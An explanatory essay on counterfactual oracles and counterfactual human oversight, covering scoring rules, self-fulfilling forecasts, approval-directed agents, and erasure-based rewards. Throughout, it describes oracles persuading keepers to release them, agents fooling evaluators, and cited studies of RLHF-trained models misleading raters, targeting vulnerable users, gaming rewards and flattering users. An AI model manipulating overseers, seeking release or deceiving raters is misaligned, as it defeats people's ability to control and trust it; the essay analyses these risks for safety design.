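# Counterfactual oracles: AI systems scored only when their answers go unread

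## Oracles, scoring and the incentive to influence readers

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. The idea appealed to people worried about machines more capable than their makers, because it seemed to leave every decision to humans. But people act on the answers they read, so an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts can increase its reward either by forecasting better or by giving answers that make the world easier to forecast. One proposed way to remove the second incentive is a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only in randomly chosen cases where nobody sees its answer.

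The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to pick actions that bring a high score, called the reward. An episode is one round of use, in which someone asks a question, the oracle answers, events unfold and the oracle may receive a reward. A myopic system tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this property crucial for one of their designs, an oracle that can choose only from a list of harmless answers. Without it, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination.

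### The case for a machine that only answers

*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that every now and then someone reinvented the idea, usually remarking that an AI that just answers questions wouldn't need any goals.

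*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, makes a more careful case. A system without access to factories can't build its way out of confinement, and its keepers can add further controls. The more interesting argument is that libertarians, communists, Kantians and utilitarians would each want different values in an AI that acts on its own, but would all accept the same description of a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. If so, its designers have far less to specify, and so far less to get wrong.

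Yudkowsky replied to the "no goals" version that answering hard questions is itself goal-directed. The system has to choose lines of reasoning, decide which information to gather and pick one reply from an enormous number of possible ones. He thought people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. He also doubted that a box would contain the system, because "human beings are not secure systems".

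Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, shared much of that doubt but still thought oracles worth studying. They judged that a system limited to answers might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous, and that much of the danger would come from how it affected its readers. The companion paper describes several ways this could happen. A very capable oracle could guess each keeper's weaknesses and choose an argument that would persuade that person, such as the promise of a world without poverty or disease. It could supply designs for useful technology with a harmful function that nobody detects. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off, even without ill intent on anyone's part.

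There was little evidence on persuasion at that time. Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in text conversations with five volunteers, who would receive $10 if they refused to let him out. He persuaded three of them to let him out. This refutes the claim that a determined gatekeeper never gives in, but with only one persuader and five people who had volunteered for a game, it is weak evidence of how often gatekeepers give in.

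### What an accuracy score rewards

Getting accurate answers from an oracle requires a score that rewards honesty. Suppose the oracle is asked to predict a quantity *F*, such as next month's rainfall, and gives the number *o*. A scoring rule computes a reward from *F* and *o*. The rule is proper if the expected reward is highest when *o* equals E(*F*), the expected value of *F*, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities.

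The standard example is squared error, where the reward is −(*F* − *o*)². The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(*F* − *o*)²] = Var(*F*) + (E(*F*) − *o*)²

The variance, Var(*F*), measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second part measures how far the answer is from the honest estimate. If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the oracle cannot change the variance, so it does best by setting *o* = E(*F*), which makes the second part zero.

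For a yes-or-no event, *F* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so E(*F*) is the probability *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the event has a 30% chance, an honest forecast of 30% has the lowest expected squared error, 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%.

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Once people read the forecast and respond to it, both E(*F*) and Var(*F*) depend on *o*, so the oracle can influence the part of the error that was supposed to be outside its control.

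### A bank run, worked through

Banks lend out most of what their customers deposit, so a bank that could meet ordinary withdrawals may fail if everyone asks for their money at once. Depositors therefore have a reason to withdraw whenever they expect others to. Suppose an oracle publishes a probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If the published figure is 50% or more, people panic and the chance of a run is 98%. If it is lower, they mostly stay calm and the chance is 5%.

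This rule is a reaction function: it gives the outcome that people bring about after reading a given forecast. Call it *r*(*o*). The expected squared error of a published forecast is then

*r*(*o*)(1 − *r*(*o*)) + (*r*(*o*) − *o*)²

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 49% | 5% | 0.2411 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.2500 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.0260 |
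| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

Two forecasts, 5% and 98%, exactly match the chance of a run that results from publishing them. A forecast that is still correct after people have read it and reacted is called a self-fulfilling answer, or a fixed point of the reaction function. No later check could show either forecast to be wrong. But the expected error is 0.0196 for the 98% forecast and 0.0475 for the 5% forecast, so an oracle that maximises accuracy publishes 98%, making a run 98% likely. By the formula above, any forecast over about 81% has a lower expected error than the 5% forecast, even if it doesn't match the resulting chance of a run.

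The rule doesn't favor catastrophe as such. At a self-fulfilling answer the second term is zero and only the variance remains, which is small when the outcome is nearly certain either way. If calm depositors ran on the bank only 1% of the time, the calm answer would have an error of 0.0099 and would win. It would win at any rate below 2%. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the general point that evaluating oracles on predictive accuracy gives them an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable. The score doesn't distinguish a good predictable world from a bad one.

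A different proper scoring rule can favor a different answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that for any strictly convex, differentiable function *g*, the rule *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*) is proper. With *g*(*o*) = *o*² this gives 2*oF* − *o*², which differs from the squared-error reward only by the term *F*². They say the extra term is harmless because the oracle has no influence over it, but in the bank example it does. Under the modified rule the expected reward at a self-fulfilling answer *p* is *p*², which is 0.9604 for the panic and 0.0025 for the calm. The panic would win even if calm depositors never ran on the bank. The two rules are interchangeable for forecasting rain, but here a designer's choice between them, even if made for convenience, can determine whether there is a run on the bank.

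The example also weakens the argument from agreement. Libertarians and communists may well both want an accurate oracle, but accuracy alone can't determine which of two accurate answers it should give. Someone has to prefer that the bank stay solvent, and in less lopsided cases people with different values will again disagree about which answer is better.

Some reaction functions allow only one self-fulfilling forecast. In a toy market that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, a company's profit after a public forecast is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the actual profit is 7.8, so the forecast is wrong because people believed it. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5 (70% of 6 is 4.2, 60% of 10.5 is 6.3, and the sum is 10.5). An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore does best by forecasting 10.5,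 well above the 6 that the company would have made without a forecast.

### How much cunning the bank run requires

The example assumes that some process compares the scores of different forecasts, taking into account how each forecast affects the outcome. A planner with a good model of depositors would do this directly. A much cruder system could do it by trial and error. If it issues many forecasts over many months and keeps the habits that scored well, it will come to make high forecasts even if nothing in it represents depositors or panic. A learner that adjusts its forecasts only in small steps might never reach the high forecasts. If it starts near 5%, every small change makes its error worse, so it stays with the calm forecast by accident.

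Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, argued that the problem also applies to a pure predictor, a program that only calculates probabilities from data. Some people had hoped that such a program would avoid it because it doesn't choose anything. Given enough data about the real world, a powerful predictor will develop a model of the world that includes itself and the people who ask it questions. When someone asks for the probability of an event, the right number depends on what those people do after seeing it. The predictor therefore issues self-fulfilling forecasts, as if its goal were to match the world to its predictions. Muehlhauser concluded that the main kinds of oracle proposed were either unsafe or as hard to build as an AI that fully shares human values.

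I think the argument proves less than that. It shows that a predictor which models its own influence must give a self-fulfilling answer if one exists, but not which one it will give. Updating probabilities on data doesn't involve comparing 0.0196 with 0.0475 and choosing the smaller. That step has to come from somewhere else, either a system that searches over its possible answers or a training process that favours whatever scored well. Which training processes supply it became a separate research question from 2019 on.

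### Steering events and getting out of the box

The bank-run oracle stays in its box, tells no lie, asks for nothing and gains only a good score in the current episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke are mainly concerned with a different danger, that an oracle will persuade its readers to release it or give it power. In their deliberately pessimistic model, the oracle can choose among many outputs, at least one of which leads to its eventual release, and release brings the highest possible reward. Any sufficiently capable oracle will then pick an output that frees it, whether or not that output answers the question. They defend this assumption by arguing that a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is also safe against weaker ones.

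Precautions against an oracle's release can do nothing about self-fulfilling answers, although people often call both dangers "manipulation". The clearest example is limiting the oracle to yes or no. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it, but a one-bit answer can still start a bank run if the question is whether there will be one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely.

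Spot checks have the same weakness. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends that people verify a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has replied so that it can't behave well just for the test. This would catch an oracle that lies to win its freedom, but the forecast of 98% would pass every time.

Myopia reduces some of the release danger, because an oracle that disregards later episodes has no reason to use this one to prepare an escape that would benefit it only in a later one. It doesn't prevent the bank run, since the forecast, the panic and the score all fall within a single episode. It also doesn't stop an oracle from seeking release if release would benefit it before the episode ends, which is the case Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

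Giving self-fulfilling answers also takes much less ability than persuading a wary keeper to release the oracle, which might require superhuman skill. A mediocre forecaster with a large audience can move a market. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that weak manipulative oracles already exist as news aggregators, which feed users stories that reinforce their existing views.

The idea of breaking the loop by chance was circulating well before their paper. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a nonprofit that worked on AI risk. In the discussion below it, one commenter mentioned an existing proposal to ask an oracle for the forecast that would be accurate if a random event caused the forecast to be discarded. The commenter also raised the difficulty that the oracle would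 know someone was going to ask a future instance of it the same question.

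## 2014–2016: Asking for human approval only at random

The 2012 commenter wanted a random event to discard an oracle's forecast. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using chance to choose which of an AI system's decisions a person would review. He was thinking about systems that act, such as trading programs or warehouse machines, which make far more decisions than people can review. The person would review only a tiny sample, and the system would handle every decision as it predicted that person would want.

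Paul Christiano worked this out on his AI control blog. The post on approval came out at the end of 2014, and the posts on random consultation followed over the next two years. Arbital, a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, hosts undated copies. Christiano also reprinted the approval post in the 2018 collection *Iterated Amplification*, so readers who find it there may think he wrote it that year.

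### Approval-directed agents

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an AI agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed, whereas a goal-directed agent picks the action it expects to bring about some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays moves that win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think good, even if they lose.

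Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm. If designers give a goal-directed agent the wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the problem from them. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur merely does sloppy work, and people notice. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* discusses Yudkowsky's example of an agent that considers taking apart its user's brain to learn what the user wants. Even with a poor model of people, the agent could predict that the user would object.

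Because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, he can oversee many Arthurs at once, and Arthur can make a choice in a fraction of a second based on what Hugh would say after hours of thought. But Arthur needs a way to learn what Hugh would say.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano's answer, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, is a procedure with four steps:

1. The system reaches a decision that calls for human feedback, such as whether to buy a certain asset.
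2. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
3. On heads, it consults a human and supplies the relevant context. The human may answer long after the system has acted.
4. Whether the coin shows heads or tails, the system predicts what the human would say on heads and uses that prediction in its decision.

If the AI consults its overseer on a random 0.001% of decisions, a million decisions need about ten consultations. At three hours each, these take 30 hours. Reviewing all million decisions for one minute each would take more than 16,000 hours and give each decision much less thought. Because the answers can come slowly, the "human" could also be a committee or even, in Christiano's extreme example, a democracy.

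The system is trained to predict what someone would have said in a consultation that never took place. As long as the system can't foresee the coin flip, this is an ordinary conditional prediction, like forecasting whether a match will go ahead if it rains. Let *H* be the human's answer and *x* the case. The system estimates E(*H* | *x*, heads), the average answer it should expect in that case if the coin lands heads. When the coin does land heads, the estimate is checked against the human's actual answer. If the system could predict that the coin would land tails, it would not need to prepare for this check.

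The consultation rate stays above zero for two reasons. First, a person who steps in once a century will have forgotten how to do the job. This requirement is easy to meet, since one person can review a few decisions a day drawn from thousands of machines. Second, the system needs training data. A sophisticated system could learn a lot from indirect evidence. For example, someone who asks it to be careful with some boxes will presumably object to a plan that drops them. A weaker system might need frequent consultations, though many similar systems could share the answers. Christiano also considers a predictor good enough to work out what an imaginary, fully trained overseer would say, without any real consultations. He sets this aside because a real consultation gives the predictor a concrete event to predict.

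With a strong predictor, Christiano says, any failure of the scheme comes from either a rare prediction error or a mistake the human would have made too. The system might even outperform a live supervisor, because it can act on the judgment the supervisor would reach after hours of thought. With a weak predictor, the system will make errors that a human would have caught, but in his view none of its failures will come from having different preferences from the human's.

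That distinction seems too neat. A predictor that consistently underestimates how much its overseer minds legal trouble will buy the same dubious assets as a system that doesn't care about the law, and a resulting lawsuit is just as harmful if the cause was an error of judgment.

Christiano proposed testing whether a predictor is good enough by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate on it at length, and checking whether the AI or a human deciding quickly better predicted the result. He thought that an autonomous weapon with a human in the counterfactual loop could meet the most common human-rights objections if it passed this test, though he worried more that such weapons would make killing easy. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues attempted something close to the prediction part, studying whether machine learning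 could predict slow, careful judgments of the kind that go into medical advice or criminal verdicts. They gave their slides a rueful subtitle about spending a million dollars without getting a conference paper.

### What random selection guarantees

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argued that his scheme was close to ordinary practice in machine learning. Developers usually collect examples, label them with the right answers, train a system and deploy it. This goes wrong when the world changes after training, or when the system picked up a pattern that held in the training examples by coincidence. Counterfactual oversight addresses both problems by drawing the training examples from deployment. People label a random subset of the cases the system handles, choosing each one only after the system has acted on it.

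Let *a* be the system's action in case *x*. If the coin is independent of both, then

P(*x*, *a* | heads) = P(*x*, *a* | tails)

so the cases that people label have the same distribution as the cases they don't. If the system acts badly in 4% of its decisions, the expected share of bad actions among the labelled cases is also 4%. As with the spot checks in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the system can't save its good behaviour for the review. Christiano added that in practice researchers would probably never need a cryptographically secure random generator. He wanted to show that an almost perfectly robust solution exists at a modest price.

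The guarantee is about average performance, and ten reviews give only a rough estimate of that. A system that failed 26% of the time would still pass all ten about one time in twenty. Rare disasters are even harder to catch. If the system makes a terrible decision once in 100,000, a million decisions will contain about ten, and the chance that the ten reviews include any of them is about 0.01%. Christiano's conclusion that a learner which behaves well on training data must behave well in use therefore requires many more than ten labels, or a predictor that already models most of what its overseer cares about.

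By 2016 Christiano was describing a less random approach. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) profiled his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight", for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had recommended a $50,000 grant. In the profile, Christiano suggests that people review the decisions where feedback would most reduce uncertainty. For example, a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar alert, and is uncertain whether it should have, would send the case to an evaluator. This makes much better use of each label, but the equation above no longer holds. A phone that is confident in a wrong decision will never send that decision for review, so keeping the guarantee requires some random reviews as well.

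### Rarity and the incentive to persuade

So far the argument has assumed that the human's judgment is worth predicting. But a system might also gain by changing that judgment, even if people review only one in 100,000 of its decisions.

Suppose its reward is the human's rating when the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Let *A*(*a*) be the expected rating of action *a* from someone who has read about it, and *p* the chance of heads. The expected reward is

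*p* × *A*(*a*)

Since *p* multiplies every option's expected reward equally, it doesn't change which option is best for the system. If a sound plan would get a rating of 0.6 and a bad plan with a persuasive justification would get 0.8, those are also their expected rewards when people rate every decision. When people rate one decision in 100,000, the expected rewards fall to 0.000006 and 0.000008, but the system still chooses the bad plan because its expected reward is higher.

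Rarity would matter if persuasion carried a penalty on every decision. With a penalty of 0.01 each time, the persuasive plan would still be worthwhile at *p* = 1, where it gains 0.2, but not at *p* = 0.00001. Honest effort with the same penalty would also stop being worthwhile, though, so the system would become lazy as well as harmless. If a system that learns by trial and error got only ten ratings per million decisions, it would also have fewer chances to discover flattery, but equally few to discover good work.

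*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's later programme, proposes heavy punishment to address the worry that an agent will learn only to look obedient. People would thoroughly evaluate the agent's explanations of its actions at random and punish it severely if any seemed subversive. If *p* is the chance of an evaluation, *q* the chance that the evaluator spots the trick and *F* the penalty, the expected penalty is *pqF*. A large *F* can make up for a small *p*, just as a steep fine lets a railway employ few ticket inspectors, but no penalty can make up for a *q* of zero. The evaluator reads explanations that the agent wrote, and an agent that is good enough at writing them will drive *q* down.

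### Telling the system what to do, or rating its proposal

The incentive to persuade depends on what the human sees before giving a judgment. Suppose a system decides how much to refund a dissatisfied customer. If the coin lands heads, a manager could choose an amount *h* without seeing the system's figure *a*, and the system's reward could be −(*h* − *a*)². Alternatively, she could read the system's proposal and rate it from 0 to 1.

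If she chooses independently, the system's proposal can't change *h*, so the system does best by predicting her choice honestly, as with the rainfall forecast. If she instead rates the proposal, her reaction to it is itself the reward, unlike in the bank run. She might have chosen $40 on her own, yet give 0.9 to a well-argued proposal for $90.

Christiano's descriptions vary on this point. In the loop post, the system does what a human "would have told it to do", which suggests an independent instruction, but in the training-data post the learner tries to do what the evaluator "would rate highly". In another post on Arbital, he uses "act-based" for both agents that do what the user would approve of and imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do. He emphasises that neither needs much understanding of people to know that it shouldn't kill its user. Ryan Carey, a researcher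 who commented on that post, agreed that this holds for actions of the sort humans usually take, but doubted that it would hold for a system that searches all possible actions for the one with the best score. His doubt applies most directly to ratings, since a strange proposal might win a high rating, but a human choosing independently would seldom think of it.

The system can still influence instructions that the human gives independently. In Christiano's version, the system supplies the context, so it could select facts that lead the human to a particular answer. It may also act before the human replies. If a trading program has already bought an asset and pushed up its price, a human who then looks at the market can't independently judge what she would have done. Preventing this requires collecting her answer before the system acts, or holding back the action whenever the coin lands heads.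 Counterfactual oversight then comes very close to the counterfactual oracle, and Dai (2019) later equated the two in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

People still use ratings because it is easier to recognise a good proposal than to produce one. An amateur can see that a grandmaster's move was strong after seeing how the game went, but could not have told the grandmaster to play it. A system trained on the amateur's independent instructions learns to play like the amateur. Taylor (2016), a research agenda influenced by Christiano, treats human imitation and informed oversight as separate problems. Informed oversight means giving a rater enough information to judge a system's work accurately, which is hard because the rater depends on the system for much of that information.

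### Would Arthur try to sway Hugh?

Christiano claimed that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", unlike AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises its future reward. He reasoned that Hugh can rate actions Arthur did not take, so Arthur can consider how Hugh would rate each option without assuming that Arthur has already chosen it.

Suppose Arthur can either wait or send a message that would win Hugh over completely. The ratings might be as follows.

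| | Hugh's rating of waiting | Hugh's rating of sending the message |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh hasn't read the message | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Hugh has read the message | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An agent like AIXI sends the message because it would get a rating of 0.9 for sending it and 0.7 for waiting. Arthur first estimates the chance *q* that Hugh will have read the message by the time he gives his ratings. The expected rating is then 0.7 − 0.5*q* for waiting and 0.1 + 0.8*q* for sending, so Arthur sends the message only if *q* is above about 46%.

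Hugh will read the message only if Arthur sends it, so if Arthur expects to send it he will, and otherwise he will wait. The approval rule therefore allows two self-fulfilling answers, as the bank run did. It improves on the bank-run oracle in one respect, because Arthur doesn't choose the manipulative answer for its higher score, but it doesn't ensure that he waits. When readers of the post pressed him on this, Christiano accepted that some ambiguity remained and said he relied more on other protections. He would keep each action too small to contain a whole takeover plan, and would define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen.

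That definition sets *q* to zero, and Arthur waits. This works well for physical actions, since Hugh can consider a plan to drive across a weak bridge without anyone driving across it. It works much less well for messages, which are an oracle's only actions, because Hugh has to read a message to rate it. If reading it wins him over, that happens before he gives his rating.

### What models have learned from ratings

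Researchers can now test some of this on language models, because developers train them on ratings from people who have read their output. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts a model towards output that raters prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, though nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about reading passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. The time limit probably made the effect larger, which supports Christiano's case for letting overseers deliberate for hours over a few decisions.

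In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This fits the algebra above, in which rare opportunities for manipulation can still shape what a system learns. A random review of ten conversations would include no vulnerable user about 82% of the time, so it could miss the behaviour. Because the users were language models, the experiment is better evidence of what this kind of training rewards than of how easily real people are manipulated.

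A milder case involved real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Since several changes went out at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

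Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method much closer to approval-direction. They rewarded an agent for each step according to how promising an overseer judged it, and gave no credit for what later steps achieved. In three test settings, ordinary reinforcement learning led agents to game their reward through multi-step plans. The new method prevented this even when the overseer could not detect the gaming. It does not protect against a single step that fools the overseer, such as a persuasive answer.

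## 2017–2018: Scoring an oracle only when its answer is erased

Christiano's overseer has to read a message in order to rate it, so the message can persuade the overseer before the rating is made. Stuart Armstrong avoided this by scoring the oracle only on answers that nobody reads. An automatic process hides a few of the oracle's answers at random, waits to see what happens, and scores them against the outcome. People read the other answers, which get no reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave this design, the counterfactual oracle, its standard form in 2017.

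The formula appeared a little earlier, as the "Scoring Oracle", in *AI safety*, a set of slides Armstrong made for the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the series with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May and June 2016. The oracle gives a number *M* as its estimate of a positive quantity *U*. It earns 2*MU* − *M*² if an erasure event occurs and nothing otherwise.

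That July, Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, called it the "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and described two others, one that picks an item from a list for people to verify and one that works for a limited time inside a virtual world. He concluded that the virtual-world agent was the only one of the three that a slightly faulty implementation would make unsafe. By 2017 he had dropped that agent, and his paper with O'Rourke covers the counterfactual oracle and a "low-bandwidth" oracle that chooses from a short list. In *Oracle paper*, the post announcing that work, Armstrong compared the problem to a cryptographic one in which Alice must get an answer from her oracle without letting it pass key information to an eavesdropper, Eve.

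### Assuming that some message always works

The design has to withstand Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic model, in which some message will always get the oracle released and earn it the highest possible reward. The model doesn't depend on knowing which message that is or why it works.

Suppose the highest reward is 1 and an honest forecast earns 0.6 on average. If people read every answer before it is scored, the oracle gets 0.6 for an honest forecast and 1 for the message that frees it. Making it a better forecaster raises the 0.6, but never above 1.

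Better guards or a shorter list of answers might keep the message from working, but Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe even if the message existed and the oracle knew it. So they removed the oracle's reward for having the message read.

### One episode, step by step

1. Someone puts a question to the oracle, such as what a company's profit will be next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, *o*, to an automatic system. Nobody sees it yet.
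3. A random process, which the oracle can neither foresee nor influence, determines whether an erasure event occurs. The chance of this is the erasure probability, ε.
4. If it occurs, the system keeps the answer hidden, waits until the true value *F* comes out, and pays the oracle according to a scoring rule *S*(*F*, *o*).
5. If it doesn't occur, the system sets the reward to zero and ends the episode. Only then does the person read the answer.

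In one line, the reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 in an erased episode and 0 in a read episode.

The design depends on the episode ending before Alice reads the answer. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, a commenter suggested that the oracle could beat the scheme by answering every question with the message that leads to its release. However often answers were erased, Alice would eventually read one, and the oracle would collect its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode would already be over by then, so release may still be a disaster for Alice, but it comes too late to earn the oracle any reward.

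Suppose ε is 1% and the episode stayed open while she read. The message would then earn 1 in 99% of episodes, for an expected reward of at least 0.99. An honest forecast would earn 0.6 in the 1% of episodes where the answer is erased, for an expected reward of 0.006. If the episode closes before she reads, the message earns only what it scores as a forecast in erased episodes, and persuasive text is a poor forecast of a company's profit.

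### Why the honest answer earns the most

The expected reward for an answer *o* has one part for each kind of episode:

ε × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erased, *o*] + (1 − ε) × 0

In an erased episode nobody has read *o*, so nobody can have reacted to it. Whatever the oracle wrote, the outcome has the same distribution, and in particular

E(*F* | erased, *o*) = E(*F* | erased)

This value, μ, is the expected outcome when no one reads the forecast. In the bank-run example, the accuracy score was distorted because the forecast influenced the outcome. An unread forecast has no such influence, so a proper scoring rule works as it does for rainfall.

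For the family of rules that Armstrong and O'Rourke use, *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*), the last step takes one line. Averaging over *F* gives

*g*(*o*) + (μ − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

This is the height at μ of the tangent to the curve *g* at *o*. A strictly convex curve, one that always bends upwards, lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch. So the expected score is less than *g*(μ) unless *o* = μ, where it equals *g*(μ). The oracle's best answer is therefore E(*F* | erased), the unread-world answer. As with Christiano's rare ratings, the factor ε doesn't affect which answer is best.

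In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 5% if no forecast appears. A hidden forecast can't cause the panic it predicts, so a forecast of 98% has an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 + (0.05 − 0.98)², or about 0.91, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%.

Under erasure, the oracle also gives the same answer whichever proper scoring rule is used, including the two that could lead to different answers about the bank run, so a designer can pick one for convenience. For probabilities, for instance, *g*(*o*) = *o* log *o* + (1 − *o*) log(1 − *o*) gives the logarithmic score, which is log *o* if the event happens and log(1 − *o*) if it doesn't.

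The answer can still have effects once people read it. If the chance of a run were 60% with the answer unread, the oracle would report 60%, and under the same reaction function depositors would panic and raise the chance to 98%. The bank would almost certainly fail, even though the oracle had nothing to gain from the panic.

The choice of rule still affects which kind of episode gives more reward. With squared error, the reward in an erased episode is at most zero and usually negative, while a read episode always gives zero, so the oracle does better when its answer is read. With 2*oF* − *o*², the expected reward for an honest answer is μ², so erasure gives more reward. In either case, if the oracle could influence the random process, it would have a reason to do so. Under squared error, for example, it could make its answers look harmless enough that a careless operator skips the erasure.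 The derivation therefore requires that neither the answer nor the operator's mood affects whether an erasure occurs.

### Questions that need more than one number

An average is often not enough. To ask several questions at once, the designers add up the scores:

*R* = *I* × [*S*(*F*₁, *o*₁) + *S*(*F*₂, *o*₂) + …]

Since hidden answers can't affect the outcomes, the oracle does best by answering each question honestly. If people read the answers, the oracle might sacrifice accuracy on one question to make the others easier. The sum can also yield a whole probability distribution. For example, someone who wants to forecast next month's rainfall can divide the possible amounts into ten ranges and ask for the probability of each.

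If the outcomes form a list and the user wants only the most likely one, the reward can be 1 for naming the outcome that occurs and 0 otherwise, again only in erased episodes. The expected reward for naming an outcome is then ε times its chance of occurring, so the oracle names the most likely one. This is simpler to score, but the answer leaves out how likely the outcome is, so an outcome with a 35% chance against two rivals at 33% and 32% is reported the same way as one with a 95% chance.

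Many useful questions are conditional, such as how well a project would do if someone funded it. In his slides, Armstrong handles these by multiplying the reward by a second indicator, which is 1 if the condition *X* holds and 0 otherwise. The best answer is then E(*U* | erased, *X*), the expected value of *U* if nobody reads the answer and *X* happens anyway.

*Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, gives the example of a funder who must choose among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, fund them for a year and compare them. The oracle then names the team it expects to outperform others most consistently. If the answer is read, the funder can back that team.

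This works for an ideal reward-maximiser, but the reward is rare. The named team has a two-in-a-million chance of being one of the pair. If ε is 1%, a named team is in a scored comparison about once in 50 million episodes, each lasting a year. A system that has to learn from its rewards would learn almost nothing. The scheme makes sense only for an oracle that already predicts well and needs only an incentive to report its predictions honestly.

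Armstrong also recommended erasure as a default for any oracle design that allows it. Some designs don't allow it because they define accuracy by how people react to the answer. For those, he suggested that designers could isolate the first reader and have the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before that reader could talk to anyone else. The oracle could still gain by manipulating that reader, but not by manipulating everyone the reader might later persuade.

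### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the toy market from the first section. The oracle, a small neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a baseline, the profit it would make if nobody read the forecast. As before, if people read the forecast, the profit was 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes.

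For a company with a baseline of 6, the unread-world answer, 6, and the self-fulfilling answer, 10.5, have these errors.

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Squared error | Profit if people read it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6, and its error in erased episodes fell to zero.

The network's error in read episodes can't fall to zero. A company with baseline *b* receives the forecast *b* and then makes 1.3*b*, so the squared error is 0.09*b*². If the 26 baselines are the whole numbers from 0 to 25, the average of *b*² is 212.5 and the expected squared error is about 19.1. More training wouldn't reduce this, because the network already correctly predicts what each company would make if it didn't read its forecast.

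Readers who know the reaction function might want to correct for this, but publishing a corrected forecast changes the outcome again. If they publish 7.8 for the company above, it makes 8.88. If they then publish 8.88, it makes about 9.53. Repeated corrections approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer that the design was meant to avoid.

The experiment is weak evidence about powerful oracles. A network that gets feedback only from hidden forecasts cannot learn what happens when people read them, so the result was close to certain in advance. The market also contained no message that could free the oracle. The experiment does confirm that a learner can find the answer that would be correct if nobody read it, using only episodes in which its answer was erased.

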